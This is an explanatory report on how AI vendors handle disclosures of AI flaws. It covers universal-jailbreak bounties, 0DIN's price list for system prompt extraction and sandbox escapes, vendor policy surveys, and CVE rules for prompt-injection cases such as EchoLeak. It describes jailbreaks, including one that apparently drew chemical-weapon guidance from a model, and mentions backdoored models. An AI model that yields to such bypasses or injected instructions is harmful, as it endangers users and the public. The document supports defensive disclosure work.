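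For most harmful output, frequency matters more than any single example. A model's answers vary, so a user can keep regenerating a response until something offensive appears, and a bounty on offensive answers would mostly reward people for retrying. A vendor needs many reports in the same format to find out whether a new model produces more slurs than the last one. Google asks people to send these reports through the feedback tools in its products, and SecurityWeek notes that they should include the model used, the context and other metadata.

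A universal jailbreak doesn't fit that process, because the finder needs to explain a method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for reporting unlawful content. When they used the button, they got no acknowledgment and had no way to track the report. The form carried a warning that submitting it didn't guarantee any action. Neither had a place to describe how the jailbreak worked.

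An email address at least allows a full explanation. Anthropic provides one for jailbreaks and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Its bounty policy sets a deadline of three business days for acknowledging vulnerability reports but none for answering jailbreak emails. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also directs model issues to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

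Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this silence, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They don't identify a vendor that ignored a report for this reason, and a sender who gets no reply can't tell whether the vendor fears a lawsuit or is understaffed. The Fable 5 case still shows why a vendor might want someone to read these reports promptly. One report of a bypass, which Anthropic considered minor, kept the model offline for more than two weeks.

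### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI accept that some jailbreaks endanger people other than the user, and they pay for a narrow group of them. In August 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it would pay invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic would count a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

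The researchers tested a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a written list of principles about what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and let them use any technique against a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten questions. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks of that system were hard to find, but weaker evidence that narrower ones were, because a method that worked on nine questions still counted as a failure.

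Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for a round on an updated system, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks elicited information related to biological threats. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a top reward of $35,000 in Anthropic's current program.

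OpenAI began with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a ten-level biology and chemistry challenge for ChatGPT agent. A similar challenge that autumn, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), required a jailbreak prompt to work from a clean chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. Only the first universal jailbreak would earn the full $25,000, which limited OpenAI's costs however many existed. The first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts would get $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward.

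| Announced | Model | Task for a universal jailbreak | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with unreleased safeguards | Ten forbidden questions | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased safeguards | Questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
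| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five biology questions | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

These rules make a jailbreak much more like an ordinary bug. The program names the affected model and defines success in advance, and a triager can check an entry by pasting the prompt into a new chat. OpenAI now pays more for one of these jailbreaks than its usual maximum base reward for a critical security flaw in ChatGPT, which Pogorelec puts at $30,000.

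Requiring an answer to every question makes the challenge hard. If a prompt has a 90% chance of getting each answer, and the chances are independent, it will get all ten only 35% of the time. With five questions it succeeds 59% of the time, so OpenAI made the challenge easier when it halved the number, unless it also chose harder questions. A broad test partly fits the threat, since making a weapon takes several steps and an attacker may need help with most of them, but an attacker who knows the other steps needs help with only one. The Forum post argues that a terrorist group may need a jailbreak to work only once, and that vendors should pay for much less reliable jailbreaks.

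The programs are also secretive. Applicants must be accepted and sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI's nondisclosure terms for GPT-5.5 cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so participants can't tell the public whether anyone has won. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published jailbreak could help attackers before the vendor blocks it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

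Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. After the export controls, it launched a program for Fable 5 that lets anyone report a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, though it doesn't pay for reports. Finders may tell other affected vendors, and they may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to government pressure, which is plausible given the timing, and they want Anthropic to do the same for biology. More caution may be justified in biology, because software companies can often patch a flaw within days of learning about it, while a defense against a new pathogen takes far longer.

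### British advice on safeguard bypasses

*From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute, examines whether ordinary disclosure practice could work for jailbreaks. It calls jailbreaks and similar techniques "safeguard bypasses", and Professional Security reports that it distinguishes bounty programs from disclosure programs for such bypasses. The post draws partly on the institute's experience judging a contest in which people attacked AI agents.

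The agencies broadly welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They expected such programs to encourage responsible disclosure and help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. They also warned that triage could be expensive and that having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer.

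They advise developers to define clearly what counts as success, as the universal-jailbreak bounties do with fixed questions. Developers should also review their safeguards and deal with any weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders, who would otherwise spend their time on known problems. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing. This matters more for jailbreaks than for most software flaws because a small change in wording or in the earlier conversation can change the model's answer.

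The agencies left open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. The same model might run a homework helper or an agent with access to a laboratory's ordering system. Anthropic's draft scale partly addresses this problem for cyberattacks by rating what the attacker gains, but other kinds of harm still need a similar scale. The agencies also asked how companies should cooperate on attacks that work across several models. The nondisclosure agreements make that cooperation harder.

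### Microsoft's list of content categories

Microsoft lists content issues in the same document as its security ratings, but it classifies them as in or out of scope for investigation instead of giving them a severity rating. Its eleven content categories include weapons, election integrity, hate speech, self-harm, unfair treatment and inappropriate language. Microsoft's staff consider how deep the model's answer goes, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. They concentrate on finished products and public services rather than experimental systems.

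A finder with an in-scope report can therefore expect Microsoft to look into it, which a thumbs-down button doesn't offer. It is less clear what happens next, because the document doesn't rank detailed instructions for making a weapon above a string of profanity if both are in scope. Microsoft's 2024 bounty table also set rewards by severity, so a content report without a rating would have had no obvious reward. Microsoft may have good reason to leave the ratings out for now. Its security staff can check whether an attacker reached another user's data, but they have no comparable way to weigh hate speech against encouragement of self-harm. Microsoft describes its standards as still developing, and it is working with Anthropic on the severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

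The categories also include some reports that the security ratings handle badly. The information integrity category covers false or misleading content "created with the intent to deceive". A hallucinated court ruling probably doesn't qualify, because nobody intended to deceive anyone. The false email summary from the planted-email example ranks lowest on Microsoft's security scale, but it might qualify here, because an attacker wrote the hidden instructions to deceive the reader.

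Microsoft's security team can't accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to the reporting features in Microsoft's products or to a general reporting page.

### Mozilla's price list

A finder can also sell a jailbreak to someone other than the model's developer. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that covers models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. The prices in 0DIN's *Program Scope* depend on what the attacker gains:

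| Flaw | Price |
|---|---|
| Revealing a system prompt | $100 |
| Jailbreaking a model's safety guardrails | $500–$1,000 |
| Escaping the sandbox in which a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Making an app or agent disclose private data | $1,000–$5,000 |
| Making it change or delete data | $2,500–$7,500 |
| Making it run commands or code | $5,000–$15,000 |
| Extracting a model's weights | $15,000 |

0DIN separates jailbreaks from attacks on apps by asking whether the attacker can read, write or execute something without authorization. If the attack affects only what the model says, it is a jailbreak. The vendors draw roughly the same line, but 0DIN uses it to set prices and pays for both kinds of attack. The lowest-paid attack that runs commands earns five times as much as the highest-paid jailbreak. However, 0DIN doesn't pay for jailbreaks that get Claude models to discuss illegal drugs, and it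 marks system prompt extraction as not applicable for every model it lists.

OpenAI's $50,000 reward is fifty times 0DIN's maximum for a jailbreak, so someone with a universal biology jailbreak has far more to gain by applying to OpenAI. 0DIN suits finders with more ordinary jailbreaks. People who set out to find jailbreaks can also enter contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. Neither Mozilla, which runs 0DIN, nor a contest organizer can retrain Claude or update Google's filters, so a jailbreak may keep working after its finder is paid.

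## How do policies differ across the AI industry?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have detailed rules for AI reports, but most AI vendors have none. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws of any kind and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Vendors that did mention AI nearly always accepted reports of unauthorized access to data, often accepted prompt injection and rarely accepted jailbreaks. The study, titled *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, later appeared at the USENIX Security conference as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

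### How the researchers chose vendors and read their policies

The researchers took product lists from Gartner, a market research firm, instead of relying on companies' own descriptions, because many companies advertise AI that they barely use. The lists covered nine categories, such as AI models, code assistants and chatbot platforms. Gartner's customers use them to decide what to buy, and a company can ask for a review if Gartner leaves it out. The sample therefore covers mainstream products well but small vendors poorly.

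The researchers looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files (a standard way for websites to publish security contacts), on bounty-hosting platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and through web searches. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors and collected 168 policy documents from the rest. They divided these into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor.

The researchers also extracted 422 passages for the 48 vendors that mentioned AI and labeled each by theme. Two of them independently labeled the same random sample of 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the labels probably don't depend much on who assigned them.

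### Which vendors have a channel

About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, and 16% ran a disclosure program that didn't pay. Another 21 vendors had no formal process but gave an email address or similar contact. Companies that make AI models did best, with only 8% lacking a reporting channel and 48% mentioning AI vulnerabilities. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, although attackers may find those products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

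Policies that mentioned AI were also more thorough in other ways. Of these, 67% offered safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% set out when researchers could expect a response, compared with 31%. This is presumably because companies with experienced security teams are more likely both to write complete rules and to keep them current, not because mentioning AI makes a policy more thorough. Still, someone who tests an AI product will usually have no promise of legal protection if the maker's policy doesn't mention AI.

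Only 33 bounties published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty used the same reward scale for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### What the policies accept

The researchers found 140 cases in which a policy placed a kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are the counts for the main kinds:

| Flaw as the policy describes it | In scope | Out of scope | Accepted |
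|---|---|---|---|
| A broken security goal, such as unauthorized data access | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

(The paper's text also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but neither matches the counts.)

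These rates are based on so few vendors that if one changed its rule, the rate for prompt injection would move by seven percentage points and the rate for jailbreaks by nine. A few policies could explain the gap between data poisoning and prompt injection, but the gap between broken security goals and jailbreaks is too wide for that. The rates also leave out every vendor that doesn't mention the flaw. At most ten of the 264 vendors, or about 4%, explicitly accept prompt injection.

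The 91% rate partly reflects how policies are worded. "Unauthorized access to customer data" names a harm, so a vendor has little reason to exclude it, whereas "prompt injection" names only a technique. The same attack could fall in either row of the table, depending on how the vendor described it. The high rate therefore suggests that most vendors who discuss AI apply something like an impact criterion, even if they don't call it one.

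### Why vendors exclude AI flaws

The most common reason for an exclusion, given by eight vendors, was that the flaw had no demonstrable impact. Seven said the reported behavior was expected, and five cited poor reproducibility. Four cited low risk, including GitHub, which described accepting the risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Only two said they couldn't patch the flaw.

Vendors argue that AI flaws are unfixable less often than OpenAI's and Google's statements might suggest. Most of their other reasons for excluding reports could be overcome by a better report. Five of the vendors most welcoming to AI research make exceptions to their exclusions if the finder demonstrates harm.

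The title of the published study quotes Google, and Piao and colleagues cite the sentence as an example of how vendors justify excluding harmful content. But Google wrote it when introducing a program that pays for reports of abuse risks, such as a way to flood a Google Maps listing with fake reviews. It meant that it often shouldn't switch off a feature that people misuse, and should add protections instead. Google excluded jailbreaks for other reasons, namely that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

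### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three profiles. They called 46 proactive because these vendors tell researchers what to do with a report about AI. Nine of the 46 encourage such reports and explain their rules in detail. This group includes Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, and the travel companies Priceline and Skyscanner. Skyscanner supplies a sample query for testing its AI for bias.

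Another 29 proactive vendors, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, usually with little explanation. The entry from Glean, which makes workplace search software, reads "LLM related attacks: Data exfiltration; Insecure output handling." This indicates that Glean accepts reports of stolen data, but leaves unclear whether a false summary would count.

The last eight send AI reports to a separate form or address and don't pay for them. OpenAI was in this group. "Proactive" therefore describes how clear a vendor is about AI reports, not how many it accepts.

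The silent profile is the largest, with 115 vendors that accept security reports but have no AI rules of their own. One of them, the AI code editor company Cursor, patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection, even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities. For 49 silent vendors, the platform that hosts the program offers AI categories on its submission form, taken from a list of common risks published by the security nonprofit OWASP. A finder can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor will accept the report.

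The researchers called the remaining 103 vendors restrictive, but 96 of them have no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only seven, less than 3% of the sample, explicitly refuse AI reports. One of these is the digital bank Nubank, which describes its exclusion of applications based on language models as temporary.

### Policy changes since 2018

The researchers also compared archived copies of policies from vendors that mentioned AI, and found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

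They date the next change to 2020, when Asana, a maker of project management software, added a note on prompt injection. The paper gives the month as June in one place and March in another, and the year is probably wrong too. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside demonstrated it on Twitter. That week, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) described it as what Willison was "calling prompt injection", which suggests that the name was new. Asana is unlikely to have used it two years earlier, so the researchers may have misdated an archived page.

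Piao and colleagues use this date to argue that vendors responded faster to attacks on language models than to older AI attacks. Their argument probably holds even if Asana is excluded. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to accept reports of it, in 2023. For prompt injection, the delay looks closer to a year, since several companies began accepting AI reports or widened their rules during 2023.

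Asana considers a prompt injection only if it has a "measurable security impact to Asana", so merely manipulating the model does not qualify. Read literally, this criterion excludes harm to Asana's customers, although the company would presumably regard a leak of a customer's project as harm to itself.

Companies rarely changed their AI rules until 2023, when seven did. At least twenty did so in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Of all the changes, 38% added products or flaws to a program's scope and 19% were exclusions. Vendors have mostly been opening their programs to reports about AI, though several also wrote their first exclusions for prompt extraction or off-topic chatbot answers.

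### Public incidents and academic research

Few vendors accept reports of the kinds of AI flaws that most often reach the public. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, to which journalists, researchers and users submit cases of harm from AI. In December 2024 it held 1,130 incidents, 320 of which involved vendors whose policies mentioned AI. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, misinformation 15%, and breaches of privacy 11%. By the researchers' count, only about 5% of vendors accept reports of content problems.

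Comparing 41% of incidents with 5% of vendors exaggerates the mismatch, because the 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, most of which don't mention AI flaws at all. The share for prompt injection is no higher. Acceptance rates are better evidence of the mismatch. Vendors that discuss harmful output accept it less than half the time, and those that discuss hallucinations almost never accept them.

The database has its own bias, as the researchers acknowledge, because it depends heavily on news coverage. Reporters can easily cover a chatbot's racist answer, but they may never hear of a data leak if the company fixes it first. A successful bounty program would also keep security flaws out of the database.

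Academic security research has much the same technical emphasis as the vendors' policies. The researchers examined 260 AI papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and about a quarter dealt with stealing models or recovering their training data. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model misclassify something) accounted for less than 10% of the public incidents. But security conferences attract few papers on discrimination, so the comparison can't show what academics in other fields were studying.

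Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated safety channels and share the data with outside researchers. They don't argue that bounties should cover these problems.

### Written rules and later data

Piao and colleagues read vendors' policies but not the reports submitted under them, so they couldn't observe how triage staff apply the rules. A vendor might reject most prompt injection reports even though its policy accepts them, or quietly fix a jailbreak that its policy excludes. Ten vendors ran private programs whose scope only invited researchers could see. The data also end in August 2025, before Google's AI bounty, Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*. OpenAI now pays for some of the reports it used to send to an unpaid channel, so its classification would be different today.

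A later, smaller survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), examined 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 and found a bug bounty or disclosure program for 18 of them (60%). That share is close to the 64% of vendors with a reporting channel in the Edinburgh study, even though the index favored prominent products from large companies. The researchers did not record whether the programs accepted reports of AI flaws.

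*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. Some accepted only vulnerabilities, some only incidents that had already happened, and others both. The paper found that it was often unclear what a system covered, even after a careful reading of its documentation.

The bounty platforms have data on actual reports. According to HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, more than 1,121 programs had AI in scope or received a valid AI report in 2025, a 270% increase in a year. This is far more than the 48 vendors in the Edinburgh study, partly because HackerOne serves companies in many industries. Its count also includes programs that received a valid AI report without listing AI in their scope, as one would expect from Cursor's policy.

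HackerOne (2026) found that valid AI reports rose 222% in two years, with reports of misinformation up 455% and system prompt leakage up 557%. Some programs evidently accept false output as a valid finding, although six of the seven policies that mentioned hallucinations in the Edinburgh study excluded them. HackerOne didn't publish the counts behind these percentages, so misinformation reports could have risen from only a handful. The company also sells AI testing, which gives it a reason to emphasize growth. Its previous annual report put the one-year increase in valid AI reports at 210%. If HackerOne counted the same way both times, valid AI reports grew only about 4% the following year.

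## When does an AI flaw get a CVE identifier?

An AI flaw gets a CVE ID under the same rules as any other flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the vendor itself, has to conclude that a product has a vulnerability, and the flaw has to be public or about to become public. The CVE Program doesn't let CNAs refuse an ID solely because a product uses AI, but a CNA can still conclude that a model's behavior isn't a vulnerability. When prompt injection does get an ID, the record tends to list the application around the model as the affected product, rather than the model.

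### The tests in the current rules

Version 4.2.0 of the rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) took effect on August 25, 2026. Most of the guidance on recognizing a vulnerability is a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("must"), so two CNAs can follow the rules and reach different conclusions about the same flaw.

Under rule 4.1.2, a vulnerability needs a security impact, such as more access for the attacker, less availability for the target, or another violation of a security policy. The parrot talk from MITRE's catalog tool has no such impact, while the stolen mailbox clearly does. A leaked system prompt is harder to classify. VulnCheck gave OpsTree's leak an ID because, according to the GCVE record, the hidden instructions help an attacker write further injections. Microsoft, which never treats prompt extraction as a vulnerability, would presumably have declined.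 The rule allows either decision, because the impact depends on whether the prompt was supposed to be secret.

Rule 4.1.6 probably keeps most jailbreaks out of the catalog. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability, and a classifier that blocks dangerous requests fits that description well. The rule makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific flaws in how a vendor built them. If a classifier checked only the first thousand words of a request, a user could put the dangerous part at the end, and engineers could fix the cutoff like any other bug. The rule also covers only the bypass. If an injected prompt gets past a filter and lets an attacker steal a user's email, the theft still has a security impact.

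Once a CNA has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, it should assign an ID if the flaw is or will be public and the product is within its scope (rule 4.2.2.1). If the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act on it, the CNA should also make it public (rule 4.2.2.2). A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign the ID anyway, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue (rule 4.4.3).

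Under Rule 4.2.3, which is stricter, a CNA must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the rule's examples include AI and machine learning. An episode of We Speak CVE, the program's podcast, covered this neutrality while introducing the 2024 version of the rules with Art Manion and Kent Landfield of the CVE Board.

OpenAI's exclusion of model behavior and content from its CVE assignments comes close to breaking this rule. OpenAI could reply that it excludes a kind of problem, not a kind of technology. That defense holds for rude answers, which have no security impact anyway, but it is weaker for a hijacked assistant that sends someone's mail to a stranger. OpenAI would presumably call the same leak a vulnerability if ordinary code had caused it, so its only reason for refusing to assign an identifier would be that a model caused it.

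### What a finder can do after a refusal

The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, has the right of first refusal to assign an identifier (rule 4.2.1). If it declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

For a public flaw, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it declines, doesn't answer, or has already published a policy of not assigning IDs, the case goes to a Root, an organization that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. That may be a CNA of last resort (CNA-LR), which handles flaws that no other CNA will take. OpenAI's written exclusion therefore wouldn't determine whether a published flaw gets an ID. It would only let a Root take the case without waiting for OpenAI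 to reply.

When a flaw isn't public, the finder has to open a dispute if the vendor sees no vulnerability. If the vendor agrees there is one but won't assign an ID, a finder who is also a CNA with suitable scope may assign it or ask a CNA-LR to do so (rule 4.2.1.3). This gives finders an incentive to publish, because publishing the flaw forces a decision within days, while keeping it private, as vendors prefer, can lead to a dispute for which the CNA rules set no deadline.

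MITRE runs one of the CNAs of last resort (CNA-LRs). If a supplier is unwilling to request an ID or the finder can't reach it, MITRE accepts a request from the finder, provided the claim is unique and valid under the rules. Some finders get their ID this way and give it to the supplier before publishing. A CNA-LR may limit its effort, for example by not notifying suppliers or publishing advisories (rule 2.4.3), and it often lacks the supplier's knowledge of the product. At a July 2026 CVE Program forum (CVE Program, 2026), Daniel Larson of CISA said CNA-LRs have to decide with incomplete technical information while overloaded suppliers struggle to validate findings. These problems are probably worse for prompt injection, because a failed attempt to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work.

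A new rule in version 4.2.0 could matter to people in secretive bounty programs. A CNA must offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record (rule 3.2.4.2). If it doesn't, it loses its right of first refusal, and finders may go to another CNA. The rule wouldn't release a finder from a nondisclosure agreement they already signed, but it discourages vendors from making such an agreement the only way to get an ID.

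Anyone may dispute a decision or the content of a record, and CNAs should try to settle disputes informally first (rules 4.6.1 and 4.6.2). MITRE says most disputes reach it after a record is public, often because the supplier had no security process or because of communication problems. A disputed record stays in the catalog with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The CVE Board discussed permanently disputed records in October (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). Some participants wanted a group with multiple perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to keep both sides' views in the record and let users judge. A disagreement about an AI flaw could therefore end without a ruling.

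### The AI Working Group's playbook

The rules mention AI only as an example of a technology, so CNAs must decide for themselves how to treat a hijacked agent. The program's AI Working Group, which formed in August 2024 according to the security company Zafran, is meant to help them. In December 2024, the program reported that the group had written a survey to find out what was "CVE-able" in AI (CVE Program, 2024).

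By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products containing AI, and it asked the board for feedback. The draft dealt with prompt injection and with model deserialization bugs, in which harmful code hidden in a model file runs when software loads the file. The group emphasized that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The board discussed whether a white paper or a blog post would be the better format, and the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

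It is unclear whether the program has since published the playbook. The notes from the July 2026 forum don't mention it, but that forum was mainly about using AI to find flaws in other software. The October minutes give the group's general position but no guidance on what a CNA should do with the minority of issues that do lie in a model.

### NVIDIA's argument against IDs for models

Five days before that meeting, NVIDIA published a much fuller argument for the same position, *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. In NVIDIA's view, a model is a mathematical object stored in a file, and it does nothing until a framework (software that loads and runs models) uses it. The surrounding code controls who can query the model and what happens to its answers, and engineers can patch that code.

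NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have an ID:

1. Has the model broken a security guarantee by failing at inference, its intended job of turning inputs into outputs?
2. Does the problem belong to this one model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it, or would the ID only describe a kind of attack that works on every model?

It says the answer to both questions is almost always no. Its analogy is blind SQL injection, an attack on applications that use SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An attacker types part of a query into a field such as a search box, and the application passes it to the database. The attacker can extract private data one bit at a time by sending many small queries. The database answers each query as designed, so the flaw is in the application, which let the attacker write queries.

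NVIDIA applies this reasoning to model theft, training data leaks, and jailbreaks. In each case the model is working normally, and the application should have restricted access, monitored queries, or filtered the output. If harmful code runs when someone loads a model, the flaw is in the framework or the file format, and converting the file to a safe format removes the danger.

The one exception is a model with a deliberate backdoor. An attacker who tampers with the training data can make an image classifier mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. The damage is in one set of weights, which people can identify and stop using. NVIDIA says such a model may warrant a CVE ID, although it thinks checking where data and models come from is often a better answer. CNA rule 4.1.8 also supports assigning an ID, since it allows a CNA to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

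NVIDIA's first question excludes too much. If a model's intended function is only to apply its weights to an input, it can hardly ever fail, since even a backdoored classifier does that correctly. GitHub's server also ran its code as written when it executed Wiz's commands, and nobody took that as a reason to withhold an ID. The CVE definition depends on whether someone can use a weakness to violate a security policy, which can happen even when the product runs exactly as built. The decision therefore has to rest mostly on the second question, which is much better.

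The SQL analogy is also imperfect. Developers can reliably use a database safely by sending the command and the user's text separately, but a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. An application can therefore still be vulnerable even if its developer wrote it carefully.

### Arguments for IDs on models

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely must get its own ID; otherwise, they must all share one. For prompt injection, the choice depends on how much the application needs the model to do. An email assistant can ask for confirmation before it sends anything, so one that doesn't ask has a flaw of its own, as NVIDIA would argue. An agent that has to read strangers' messages, handle secrets and act without supervision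 may have no secure option, in which case a single ID would make more sense. A CNA that is unsure should give each application its own ID, which matches NVIDIA's position.

Products that contain copies of the same model may be treated differently. Products that are vulnerable because they share code must share one CVE ID (rule 4.2.13), but the rules don't specify whether a model's weights count as code. If weights do count, ten products built on the same defective weights would share one record, which would show all ten vendors that they had the same problem.

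Several people in the security industry want identifiers for more AI flaws than NVIDIA does. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) accepts that CVE doesn't currently cover attacks such as poisoning and evasion (inputs designed to make a model misjudge them), but argues that vulnerability sharing should be modernized for this reason. Yonatan Keller of Zafran argues that if every researcher describes a poisoning attack differently, other companies will find it harder to detect the attack, defend against it and set deadlines for fixing it. All three companies have an interest in the outcome, since NVIDIA publishes models and the other two sell security products.

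Keller's argument doesn't depend on whether a fix exists, so on this point it is closer to the CVE program's rules than NVIDIA's second question is. Under those rules, CNAs should assign IDs with or without a fix, and an ID assigned in a doubtful case is meant to let people discuss the issue. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a naming program at the July forum. He was talking about the growing number of records, not AI models, but if CVE's purpose is to name things, an ID can be useful before anyone knows what to do about the flaw.

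The strongest case for giving a model a CVE identifier is a defect in one version of a downloadable model. Suppose version 2 recites passwords from its training data whenever it sees a certain phrase, and versions 1 and 3 don't. NVIDIA would call this a leak of training data, which applications should guard against, but most users would find it easier to switch to version 3 than to build a filter. Everyone who has downloaded the model needs to know whether they have version 2, and an identifier would help them in the same way that GitHub's record helped companies running its software. They would need this information whether an attacker planted the defect or it arose by accident, so there is little reason to limit NVIDIA's exception to deliberate backdoors.

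The case for a CVE identifier is weaker for hosted models, because the vendor replaces the model for everyone and users have nothing to install. A general tendency to follow planted instructions isn't specific to any version, so a CVE record for it would have to list almost every language model in use, and customers would learn very little from it.

Neutrality about technology prevents a CNA from rejecting a report just because the product is a model, but the finder still has to show a security impact.

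### What three records identify as the flaw

The record for CVE-2024-3303, a GitLab flaw that exposed private issues through prompt injection, looks much like one for an ordinary software flaw. GitLab (2025) lists its own product as affected, gives three ranges of vulnerable versions, starting with 16.0, and tells customers to upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later. A finder reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty. GitLab reserved the ID in April 2024 and published the record ten months later.

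The record doesn't identify the AI feature involved, the model behind it or what GitLab's engineers changed. It links to an issue in GitLab's tracker and to the original bounty report, but both require permission to read. The CNA rules recommend at least one reference that anyone can open without logging in (rule 5.3.3.1). Customers can tell from the record whether they need to upgrade, but other developers can't learn from it how to avoid the same mistake.

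CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft describes it as "Ai command injection" that let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. GCVE (2025) shows a dash instead of a version number for the product. The record has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, which CNAs must use when customers can't run the product themselves (rule 5.1.11.1).

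exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory in which Microsoft says it had already fully mitigated the Copilot flaw and issued the ID for transparency. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft doesn't disclose whether it changed the model, added a filter or restricted what Copilot can send out. Naming Copilot was reasonable regardless, because Copilot exposed its customers' data. The ID also gives researchers and customers a common name for the attack, which is the main benefit of an ID for a hosted service. Microsoft could have fixed the flaw without one, and several flaws in agents that work on GitHub never received an ID.

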